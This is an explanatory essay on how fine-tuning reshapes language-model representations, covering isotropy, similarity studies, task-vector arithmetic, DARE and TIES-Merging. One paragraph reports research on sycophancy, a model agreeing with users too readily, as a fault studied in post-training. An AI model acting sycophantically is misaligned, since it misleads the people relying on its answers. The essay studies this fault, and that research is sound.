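In one study, researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to predict how similar people judge two sentences to be. The correlation between BERT's predictions and the human ratings, multiplied by 100, rose from 54.1 to 84.4. Isotropy, which measures how evenly embeddings spread across directions, rose from 0.000011 to 0.0041. This was a large proportional increase, but the space remained extremely uneven, so a more even spread is unlikely to explain the improvement.

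The role of the dominant directions did change. Centring the vectors and removing the top 12 directions raised the untuned BERT's score from 54.1 to 69.2, so those directions had mostly been obscuring similarity of meaning. Doing the same to the fine-tuned model lowered its score from 84.4 to 82.1. Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that fine-tuned models rely heavily on a few top directions, but a drop of only 2.3 points suggests a more moderate reliance. Removing the weakest 700 of the fine-tuned model's 768 directions lowered its score by only 1.5 points, so the top 68 were almost sufficient, but the information was not confined to the top 12.

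They also divided the word vectors into 27 clusters and moved each cluster's centre to the origin, which removes the differences in position between clusters. This raised the untuned BERT's score by 13.6 points and lowered the fine-tuned one's by 4.3, so the clusters' positions mostly hindered the task before fine-tuning and helped after it. Rajaee and Pilehvar connect this with word frequency. Common and rare words occupy different areas in plots of the untuned models, but not in plots of the fine-tuned ones. A plot shows only two dimensions, so frequency may still be readable from the others, and the change looks more like a re-weighting of dimensions than a merging of the two groups of words.

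Fine-tuning can also make the space less even. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) used the same measure and found that training BERT to recognise what a user wants lowered isotropy on every dataset tested. The training objective may explain the difference. Rajaee and Pilehvar trained their models on the cosine similarity between sentence vectors, which directly penalises similar vectors for unrelated sentences, whereas ordinary classifier training has no such penalty.

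The direction of change also varies between stages of post-training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the hidden states spread. Effective rank fell steadily during reinforcement learning, unlike in the two earlier stages. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition maths problems than before when given 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when given 256. This fits the idea that lower effective rank goes with a narrower range of solutions, though it doesn't show that one causes the other.

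Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, examined much smaller regions. They studied two faults, getting stuck in repetition and agreeing with users too readily (sycophancy). For each, they estimated the few directions that best describe the model's internal activity when it shows the fault, and measured how much these changed during training. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are $r$ perpendicular unit directions from two versions of a model, the overlap is

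$$S = \frac{1}{r}\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2$$

which is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if they are perpendicular. Supervised fine-tuning moved the subspace substantially. Training on rewards mostly kept it in place and changed how often the model entered the region, or how strongly the region affected its output.

This is compatible with the fall in effective rank, because a space can narrow overall while a particular subspace keeps its orientation. It is also a reason not to treat all post-training as one kind of change. But repetition and sycophancy are behaviours, and their directions could move while the distances between word meanings stay the same.

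### A reorganisation of meaning, or of ratings?

A recent study appears to provide more direct evidence against preservation. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on people's ratings of how they experience words through the senses and the body. For example, the model had to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience "apple" by seeing. They trained the English version on ratings of 2,358 words on 11 scales, six for the senses and five for movements of parts of the body. They trained a Dutch version on the same number of words, using only the sensory scales, and a third version on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception.

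Wu and colleagues tested the models on 1,572 other words. They treated each word's ratings as a vector and used RSA to compare the distances between words with those in the human data. On English words, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after English training and to 0.58 after Dutch training. On Dutch words, it rose from 0.13 to 0.72 after Dutch training and to 0.64 after English training. The multiple-choice version improved much less. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the task format, but that version also had only about 3 percent as many training examples as the English version, which could explain some of the difference.

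They then scored each word by how closely the model's ratings matched people's. These scores had a correlation with the base model's of −0.05 for the English version and −0.15 for the Dutch one, compared with 0.66 for the multiple-choice version. Wu and colleagues interpret the near-zero values as a "targeted reorganization" of the model's semantic space.

That interpretation goes beyond what they measured. Every vector in the study consists of ratings the model gave in response to prompts. They used the model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and did not examine its hidden states. The correlations also compare how accurate the models were on each word, and the words a model rates most accurately can change without any change in how it orders them. Suppose the base model halved every rating. It would be wrong by 2 on a word that people rate 4, and by 0.5 on a word that they rate 1. Doubling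 every rating would correct both. If the small errors that remained were unrelated to the old ones, the accuracy scores would be uncorrelated, even though the words had kept their order and relative spacing.

Fine-tuning did more than rescale the model's ratings. The base model's ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, and rescaling could not have made them match well. But the model may have learned to use information already in its hidden states. Training on a few thousand words can't teach a model how people experience other words, so the improvement on unseen words almost certainly drew on knowledge from pre-training. The transfer between English and Dutch also suggests this.

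Training on the Dutch sensory scales also raised the correlation for distances on the movement scales, which were not part of that training, from 0.11 to 0.35. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) suggests one way this could happen, based on work with other models. It constructed 32 axes, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, from the hidden states of Llama 3 models. The positions of 360 words along these axes correlated with human ratings, from just over 0.3 on the weakest axis to more than 0.8 on the strongest. Steering "piano" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft, and in general the effect on a second axis was proportional to the cosine between the two axes. If fine-tuning moves words along one axis, it could move them along related axes in the same way, although the paper tested steering and not fine-tuning.

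The sensorimotor study is good evidence that fine-tuning can thoroughly change how a model rates words. It provides very little evidence about whether the hidden states kept their organisation, although its pattern of transfer is easier to explain if they kept much of it.

### Do assistants organise concepts more like people?

Comparisons between base models and assistants face the same problem when they rely on the models' answers. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two things was more similar to a third. Each model answered 35,000 such questions about 128 objects, such as "lion" and "banjo", and the researchers used its choices to build a map of the objects. The maps from instruction-tuned models were significantly closer to a map based on human judgements.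 Members of the same category were also closer together in these maps.

This could mean that instruction tuning increases the differences between categories. But base models are worse at following instructions, and the more often a model answers at random, the less distinct the categories in its map become. Some of the difference between base and tuned models may therefore come from how reliably they did the task.

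Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, avoided this by looking at hidden states. They used 2,539 word triplets for which people had chosen which of two words was closer to a third. They counted the model as choosing the word whose hidden state had the higher cosine similarity to the third word's. Some of the results are below, each from the model's best layer, with the assistants' prompted answers for comparison. Guessing would score about 0.50, and the average person scored 0.82 for agreement with the majority.

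| Model | Base, hidden states | Instruction-tuned, hidden states | Instruction-tuned, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OpenELM-1.1B | 0.81 | 0.80 | None valid |
| Minitron-4B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A model's answers are a poor guide to its hidden states. The smallest Qwen and Llama models gave answers that agreed with people less than half the time, even though their hidden states came close to human-level agreement. This is also a reason to be cautious about the sensorimotor ratings.

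Instruction tuning made almost no difference to the hidden-state scores for Llama and OpenELM. Qwen and Minitron had large gains, but these may not all reflect a reorganisation of meaning, because the base and instruction-tuned models received different inputs. Linhardt and colleagues gave the base models each word on its own, and gave the instruction-tuned models the same word inside a chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's message. Language models often produce extreme activations at the start of their input, which could hide differences between words when a word comes first. The template would avoid this problem by putting other text before the word. Running the base models with the same surrounding text would show how much of the gain came from training.

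Similar scores also don't guarantee similar neighbours. The Llama-3.1-8B models agreed with people on 81 and 82 percent of the triplets, but they could disagree with each other on up to 37 percent if they made their mistakes on entirely different triplets. Linhardt and colleagues give examples of mistakes that persist. In every base and instruction-tuned model, "surfboard" was closer to "toothbrush" than to "pier", at least in the layer that agreed best with people.

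## What are task vectors, and what can be done with them?

The evidence so far comes mostly from hidden states, but researchers can also compare and edit a model's weights using task vectors. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding, subtracting and combining these vectors changes a model's behaviour in fairly predictable ways, with no further training. Sums of task vectors often produce working models, which would be unlikely if each fine-tuning run rebuilt the model in its own way. However, most of the experiments measured only the edited models' outputs.

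### Three operations and a scaling coefficient

Let $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ be the base model's weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the weights after fine-tuning. The task vector and the edited model are

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\tau$$

where $\lambda$ is a number called the scaling coefficient. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and values between 0 and 1 give models part of the way there. Ilharco and colleagues replace $\tau$ with one of three things. Negation uses $-\tau$, which moves the weights past the base model and away from the fine-tuned one, to weaken a behaviour. Addition uses the sum of several task vectors, to give one model several skills. Analogy uses $\tau_C + (\tau_B - \tau_A)$, for a task that relates to C as B relates to A.

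To choose $\lambda$, they tested a range of values from 0 to 1 on held-out data. For negation, they took the largest value that kept performance on an unrelated control task above a set limit. When they summed several vectors, they used one coefficient for the whole sum, and in their image experiments values from 0.3 to 0.5 were often close to the best. Trying many values takes little compute because nothing needs retraining. The operations require models with the same architecture, and the models in all of these experiments also shared the same pre-trained starting point.

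A made-up model with only three weights shows how an analogy works. The aim is to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp reviews to train on. The available data are labelled Amazon reviews and plenty of unlabelled text from both sites for ordinary next-word training.

| Training | Weights | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | (1.0, 1.0, 1.0) | – |
| Amazon text | (1.4, 1.0, 1.0) | (0.4, 0, 0) |
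| Yelp text | (1.0, 1.3, 1.0) | (0, 0.3, 0) |
| Amazon sentiment labels | (1.4, 1.0, 0.5) | (0.4, 0, −0.5) |

Starting from the Amazon sentiment vector, we add the Yelp text vector and subtract the Amazon text vector:

$$(0.4, 0, -0.5) + (0, 0.3, 0) - (0.4, 0, 0) = (0, 0.3, -0.5)$$

Adding the result to the base model with $\lambda = 1$ gives (1.0, 1.3, 0.5), which combines the adjustment for Yelp's text with the one for sentiment. Using $\lambda = 0.5$ gives (1.0, 1.15, 0.75). The example works perfectly because each weight has only one function. In a real model, each weight takes part in many computations, so we need experiments to tell whether the arithmetic still works.

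### Subtracting toxicity from GPT-2

To test negation, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with high toxicity ratings, computed the task vector and subtracted it from the base model. They had each model generate 1,000 texts starting from the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial", and used an automatic classifier to count the toxic ones. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, so lower is better.

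| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0% | Over 10 billion |

The most important control is the random vector, which changed the weights by as much as the toxicity vector but had no measurable effect. The direction of the change therefore matters, not just its size. The last row shows that a cruder method can eliminate toxic text by destroying the model's ability to write.

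The small rise in perplexity reflects the choice of $\lambda$, since Ilharco and colleagues took the largest value that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the base model's. The main finding is how far toxicity fell within that limit. The same procedure worked less well on smaller models, cutting the share of toxic texts from 4.3 to 1.8 percent in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 percent in GPT-2 Small. On a separate set of prompts chosen to provoke toxic answers, a good deal of toxicity remained even in the large model.

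The toxicity vector also includes whatever GPT-2 learned about the style and subjects of online comments, so subtracting it could have made the model write less like a commenter in general. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic comments and subtracting the resulting vector would show how much of the effect comes from this. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model lost the concept of toxicity or only stopped using it, because it measured how many generated texts were toxic without testing whether the edited model could still recognise toxicity.

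### Adding skills and transferring them in T5

To test addition, Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six T5 models that other people had fine-tuned from the same base. One classified film reviews, two answered questions, one summarised news, one wrote questions about a passage, and one wrote sentences from a list of words. They merged the models in pairs by adding their task vectors. On average, the merged models achieved 96.7 percent of the specialised models' scores on the same tasks, and some scored higher than the specialised models. This was a demanding test because the tasks needed very different outputs and the people who trained the models hadn't planned to combine them.

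Adding task vectors from other people's models helped much less when a model was already fine-tuned for its task. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on four language-understanding tasks, then searched 427 public models for a vector that would improve performance on each task. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested the analogy with three sizes of T5, both from Yelp to Amazon and from Amazon to Yelp. The table shows the percentage of reviews classified correctly by the model built by analogy, by a model trained on the other site's labels, and by a model trained on the target site's own labels.

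| Target and model | Other site's labels | Analogy | Target site's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, T5-small | 88.6 | 89.9 | 91.1 |
| Yelp, T5-base | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Yelp, T5-large | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Amazon, T5-small | 87.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Amazon, T5-base | 90.8 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Amazon, T5-large | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 |

The analogy helped in all six cases and closed between 20 and 79 percent of the gap. But the gaps were small, since a model trained on Amazon reviews already classifies Yelp reviews well, and the largest improvement was 1.9 points. Ilharco and colleagues also used two coefficients, one for the sentiment vector and one for the two text vectors, and got better results by giving sentiment more weight. Choosing the coefficients by accuracy on held-out reviews requires some labels, even if the training doesn't.

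### Image models, and the angles between task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues got their largest effects with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned it on eight image-classification tasks, such as reading house numbers and identifying land use in satellite photographs. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest CLIP model lowered accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 percent on average, while accuracy on the general image test ImageNet fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. Adding two vectors preserved 98.9 percent of the specialised models' accuracy. The best model built from all eight vectors preserved 91.2 percent, compared with 99.4 percent for one model trained on the eight tasks together.

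Negation worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had improved accuracy most. When the base model was already good at a task, fine-tuning changed little and the task vector gave a less clear direction to move away from. This seriously limits negation's use for safety, because developers most want to remove behaviours that a model already shows strongly.

Ilharco and colleagues also measured the angles between CLIP's task vectors. Most pairs were close to perpendicular, except those from related tasks. The vectors were most similar among three tasks that involve recognising digits and between two that use satellite images. The researchers suggest that perpendicular vectors can be added with little interference.

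However, random vectors would also be nearly perpendicular, because the cosine between two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.0001 for a model with 100 million weights. Vectors for related tasks deviate from this pattern, which is more informative because it means that a fine-tuned model's position in weight space depends partly on what it learned. Perpendicular vectors can also interact. For example, a vector that changes only an early layer is exactly perpendicular to one that changes only a late layer, but applying the first changes the late layer's inputs. Ilharco and colleagues measured angles only for CLIP, so the result may not carry over to language models.

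Training settings also affected how well CLIP's vectors combined. As the learning rate rose, models built by adding vectors got worse before the individual fine-tuned models did, so a developer who plans to merge models has good reason to keep the rate low. A few hundred training steps produced vectors that combined about as well as the final ones, so most of the useful direction appears early in training.

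### A different "task vector"

Researchers also use "task vector" for something that involves no fine-tuning. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can work out the task from the examples and answer "Yellow". This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the weights unchanged. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the hidden state at the final arrow, in a middle layer, and inserted it at the same place while the model processed a new word with no examples. They extracted this vector using a different word so that it wouldn't contain the answer. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples nor the vector, they reached only 10 to 20 percent.

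The inserted vector could override the prompt. When Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of finding the next letter of the alphabet but inserted the vector for capitalising letters, the model capitalised 77 percent of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect with a more selective method. They identified the attention heads that did most to restore the right answer when the examples in the prompt had shuffled labels. They then summed these heads' average outputs for a task (ten heads in GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model) and called the result a function vector. When prompts contained no examples, adding this vector to the hidden state raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the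 models could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector carries, not the models' overall accuracy on the tasks.

The two kinds of vector differ in size as well as origin. Ilharco's task vector has one number for every weight in the model, often billions. The in-context vector has a few thousand numbers, because it is either a single hidden state or a sum of the same length. It affects the model only while someone inserts it into the model's activations.

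Hendel and colleagues state in a footnote that they borrowed the term "task vector" from Ilharco and colleagues, but later papers don't always distinguish the two meanings. *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines task vectors as weight differences but cites both 2023 in-context learning studies as examples of the approach. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the term only for hidden-state vectors, while *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) calls the vectors from both 2023 studies function vectors. It is still unclear how models build these hidden-state vectors. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

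The in-context results are evidence that a model can represent a whole task as a direction without being fine-tuned for it, but they don't show what fine-tuning does to those directions. From here on, "task vector" again means a difference in weights.

### Small changes that matter

A task vector contains a change for nearly every weight, but most of the changes are tiny and many are unnecessary. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, showed this with a method they call DARE, for "drop and rescale". It sets a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by $1-p$. If an entry was originally $\delta$, its average value afterwards is

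$$p\times 0 + (1-p)\times\frac{\delta}{1-p} = \delta$$

At $p = 0.9$, nine out of ten weights return to their pre-trained values, and the fine-tuning change to each remaining weight is multiplied by ten. The random errors this introduces largely cancel because each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of weights.

Dropping a random 90 percent of a task vector's entries had little effect on fine-tuned models from BERT to Llama 2. A 70-billion-weight maths model still did well without 99 percent of them, but the 7- and 13-billion versions did not. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) kept the largest entries instead, and found that the top 20 percent performed about as well as the full vector for models fine-tuned on eleven tasks. Since a random tenth or the largest fifth can be enough, no particular set of small changes seems to be essential. This agrees with the earlier finding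 that training almost any thin slice of the weight matrices can teach a model a task.

Yu and colleagues also compared hidden states. After they removed 90 percent of the task vector's entries, the cosine similarity with the full fine-tuned model's hidden states stayed above 0.95 at every layer. The thinned-out task vector therefore has nearly the same effect on hidden states as the complete one. This isn't evidence that fine-tuning preserves the base model's representations, because the comparison was with the fine-tuned model.

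In a side experiment, Yu and colleagues dropped 90 percent of the entries in the task vector of a 7-billion-weight maths model without rescaling the rest. The cosine similarity between the resulting model's hidden states and those of the fine-tuned model fell to about 0.68. On average, the resulting weights equal the base model's plus a tenth of the task vector, so this is close to comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one. Random errors from dropping entries can't explain the fall, because rescaling makes those errors ten times larger and the cosine stays high. Fine-tuning had therefore probably changed the hidden states quite a lot, even though it changed nearly all of the individual weights very little.

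DARE fails when the differences are large. In most of the 13-billion-weight models, they were below 0.002. WizardCoder-Python, a programming model, comes from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with additional training on 500 billion tokens of mostly code. Its weights often differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01, and dropping 10 percent of these differences lowered its score on a programming test from 63.4 to zero. When a fraction $p$ of the differences is dropped, the typical random error in an entry $\delta$ is $|\delta|\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so larger differences produce larger errors. The differences are therefore largely redundant after fairly light fine-tuning, but prolonged further training can produce changes that the model needs to perform well.

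Yu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning unlocks abilities the base model already has and doesn't introduce new ones. Their evidence is that setting 10 percent of a fine-tuned maths model's weights to zero, instead of returning them to their pre-trained values, lowered its score from 64.2 to 0.4. This shows that the model needs its pre-trained weights, but a model that had learned entirely new mathematics during fine-tuning would also need them, at least to process the question. The conclusion may still be right, since such small and interchangeable changes may not hold much new knowledge. But a task vector for a 13-billion-weight model still has more than a billion entries after DARE removes 90 percent of them, so together the changes could hold a lot of new knowledge.

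### Interference between skills

The losses from adding task vectors grow with the number of vectors added. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of interference. An important change in one vector can shrink when it is averaged with unimportant changes from others, and two vectors can change the same weight in opposite directions. Their method, TIES-Merging, discards the small entries of each vector, chooses for each weight the sign with the larger total change, and averages only the changes with that sign.

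Suppose fine-tuning changes the same weight by +0.5, −0.2 and +0.01 in three models. The simple average is about +0.10. TIES-Merging drops the 0.01 if it is among the small entries in the third model's task vector, chooses the positive sign because 0.5 is larger than 0.2, and leaves the change at +0.5. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes the same steps, followed by multiplying the change by a scaling coefficient, as in ordinary task arithmetic.

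The table shows average scores for merged T5 models, with $\lambda$ chosen on held-out data for the last two methods.

| Method | T5-base | T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 82.8 | 88.8 |
| One model trained on all tasks | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| Average of the weights | 65.9 | 59.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 |
| TIES-Merging | 73.9 | 76.9 |

TIES-Merging was slightly better than task arithmetic for T5-base and clearly better for T5-large, but it scored 9 and 12 points lower, respectively, than separate models. A single model trained on all the tasks lost almost nothing, so the network has enough capacity for all of them, and the loss comes from learning the tasks separately and adding the results. Without held-out data to set $\lambda$, TIES-Merging was worse than task arithmetic on T5-base, at 69.7 against 73.2.

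Yadav and colleagues found that changes to the same weight can have opposite signs even in models fine-tuned on the same task. Two runs can evidently learn the same skill through different changes to individual weights, so it is risky to infer from a single weight what a model has learned.

Yu and colleagues tested larger models by merging three 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, one fine-tuned for following instructions, one for mathematics and one for programming. The table gives results for task arithmetic without DARE.

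| Model | Instructions | School maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 67.2 | 2.2 | 36.6 |
| Maths only | – | 64.2 | – |
| Programming only | – | – | 23.8 |
| Instructions + maths | 67.0 | 66.3 | 28.7 |
| Instructions + programming | 68.1 | – | 31.7 |
| Maths + programming | – | 64.7 | 8.5 |
| All three | 69.0 | 58.5 | 18.3 |

The instruction and maths models combined very well, but merging the maths and programming models preserved the maths ability while losing almost two-thirds of the programming model's score. Yu and colleagues attribute this loss to the programming model, which was worse at programming than the instruction model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the merged model was far worse at programming than even the weak programming model. Applying DARE before merging all three models raised the programming score to 23.2 but lowered the maths score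 to 56.5.

TIES-Merging without DARE did worse in some cases. When it merged the instruction and programming models, the result scored zero on both programming tests, although each parent could program. Yu and colleagues tried only two values of $\lambda$, 0.5 and 1, so finer tuning might have avoided some of these failures. The models date from 2023, and their exact scores are a poor guide to how well today's much stronger models would merge. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a merged model has all of its parents' abilities.

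More recent work tries to prevent interference during fine-tuning instead of repairing it afterwards. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) require each task vector to change the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. When they removed the 10 percent of weights with the least influence on the model's outputs for one task, the model still did about as well on the others, so roughly the same weights are unimportant across tasks. They then fine-tuned only such low-influence weights, and report better results than earlier methods for both addition and negation. Their approach requires control over the original training, so it can't help with merging existing models.

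### When tasks agree or conflict

Li, Zhang and colleagues studied how the relationship between two tasks affects the result of combining their vectors. In their clearest experiment, which uses images rather than language, a model had to decide whether a coloured digit was odd or even, and the researchers controlled how the colours matched the answers. In "aligned" tasks, colour gave the same clue in both datasets, for example red for odd. In "contradictory" tasks, the second dataset reversed the clue. In "irrelevant" tasks, colour was a clue in only one dataset. They added the first task's vector at full strength and varied the coefficient on the second from −1 to 2, looking for the best model with both skills and the best model with only the first. Each cell gives accuracy on the first task and then the second.

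| Relationship | Aim: keep both | Aim: keep only the first |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8%, 88.4% | 95.0%, 50.3% |
| Aligned | 95.6%, 92.5% | 95.2%, 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 79.5%, 62.5% | 94.2%, 5.0% |

Aligned tasks combined easily but could not be separated. The best coefficient for removing the second task was zero, so no amount of subtraction helped. This could be a problem for safety work if a harmful skill relies on much the same changes as a useful one. Contradictory tasks, by contrast, could not coexist in one model. Li, Zhang and colleagues also prove results of this kind for a one-layer transformer, and report that an unlearning test on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, supports them.

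The model that scores 5.0 percent still distinguishes odd from even almost perfectly but gives them the wrong names, so reversing its answers would restore the skill without any training. If it had forgotten the distinction, it would be guessing and would score about 50 percent, as the model did in the irrelevant case. The 5.0 percent therefore doesn't show forgetting, although it looks like the most successful removal in the table.

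## Why does adding weights combine skills, and what does that say about representations?

The effects of small weight changes roughly add up in any smooth function, which explains some of the success of task arithmetic. The rest seems to come from pre-training, which leaves a network able to learn one task mostly without disturbing its answers on another. Only this effect of pre-training has much to do with how a model organises meaning. Most of the evidence for it comes from CLIP and other image models, with a few tests on T5.

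### When effects add

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a model's output for input $x$ when its weights are $\theta$. If a task vector $\tau$ is small enough, the output changes roughly in proportion to it:

$$f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\tau) \approx f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}) + \tau\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient, which records how fast the output changes as each weight changes, starting from the base model. If $\tau$ is the sum of two task vectors, the last term splits in two:

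$$f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\tau_A+\tau_B) \approx f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}) + \tau_A\cdot\nabla f(x) + \tau_B\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

The output of the merged model therefore changes by the sum of the changes that each vector would cause separately.

The function $f = w_1 w_2$ shows how the linear approximation gets worse as updates grow. Starting from (1, 1), raising either weight alone raises the output by the same amount. If one task adds 0.1 to $w_1$ and another adds 0.1 to $w_2$, the linear prediction is 1.20 and the true value is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. If each task adds 1 instead, the prediction is 3 and the true value is 4. The error is the product of the two updates, so making both ten times larger makes the error a hundred times larger.

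The two updates, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, interact even though they are perpendicular. In a full network, the interaction is approximately $\tau_A^\top H\,\tau_B$, where $H$ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to the weights. The interaction is small if the vectors are small, if the function has little curvature, or if the curvature does not link the weights that the two vectors change.

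### Why linearity is not enough

Even if effects add perfectly, merging can fail, because each task vector may change the other task's answers. Suppose a model's output is $w\cdot x$, which is exactly linear in its weights. Task A requires raising the output for input (1, 0) by 1, and the smallest update that does so is (1, 0). Task B requires raising the output for input (1, 1) by 1, and the smallest update for that is (0.5, 0.5). Adding both updates raises the outputs by 1.5 and 2 instead of 1, so both answers are wrong. If task B's input had been (0, 1), its update would have been (0, 1), and both answers would have been right.

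The two cases differ in how much the inputs overlap. In a network, the overlap between gradients plays this role. A training step on input $x'$ changes the weights in proportion to $\nabla f(x')$, so to first order it changes the output for another input $x$ in proportion to

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

This quantity is the neural tangent kernel. For the weights of a final layer that computes $w\cdot h(x)$ from the hidden state $h(x)$, the gradient is $h(x)$, so the kernel is $h(x)\cdot h(x')$. Training on one input therefore changes the output on another input more if the base model gives them similar hidden states. If pre-training has given film reviews and trivia questions very different hidden states, learning to classify the reviews should change the answers to the questions very little. This is the simplest link between task arithmetic and semantic organisation, and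 it depends on how the base model organises its inputs.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave a precise statement of what merging requires. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs for task $t$, and suppose that no two tasks share inputs. Ideal task arithmetic means that

$$f\Big(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\sum_t\lambda_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x\in D_t\\ f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task}\end{cases}$$

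A network has weight disentanglement if each task vector adds a separate part to its output, and that part is zero outside the vector's own task's inputs. The merged model then behaves on each task's inputs as if only that task's vector had been added, and behaves like the base model on all other inputs.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that weight disentanglement is equivalent to the formula above, so it restates what successful arithmetic requires without explaining why trained networks come close to it. The definition is still useful because it doesn't require linearity. For example, if a network's output were $w_1^2$ on one task's inputs and $w_2^3$ on the other's, updates of any size would combine perfectly.

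For two tasks, the disentanglement error is the share of task A's predictions that change when task B's vector is added, plus the share of task B's predictions that change when task A's is added. If those shares are 3 and 5 percent, the error is 0.08. In CLIP, the error was low in a region around the base model's weights and rose as the coefficients that scale the vectors passed 1, which may be why the best coefficient is usually below 1. The error must be zero when both coefficients are zero, so the informative result is that it stayed low at coefficients large enough for the vectors to have a useful effect. The low-error region was larger in larger models.

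The only language model in the study was T5-base, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned on film reviews and on question answering. It had a similar region of low error, but one pair of very different tasks is weak evidence. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), attributes this modular structure to large pre-trained models in general. That claim is much broader than one language-model experiment can support.

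### How much linearity explains in CLIP

To test the first-order account, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied the task vectors for eight image-classification tasks to a linear approximation of CLIP, in which the vectors' effects add exactly. They also fine-tuned the linear approximation itself. The table gives average accuracy on the eight tasks after adding all eight vectors. The figures in brackets show how much of the separate models' accuracy remained after merging.

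| Method | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary task vectors, real network | 71.4% (76.5%) | 85.1% (88.8%) |
| Ordinary task vectors, linear approximation | 57.1% (81.9%) | 75.2% (90.0%) |
| Linear approximation fine-tuned directly | 76.5% (85.4%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

With the same task vectors, the linear approximation gained 8.7 points in the smaller model, compared with 23.0 for the real network, and 10.8 points in the larger one, compared with 20.7. It therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths to a half of the benefit. The updates were large enough that the nonlinear part of the network's response also mattered.

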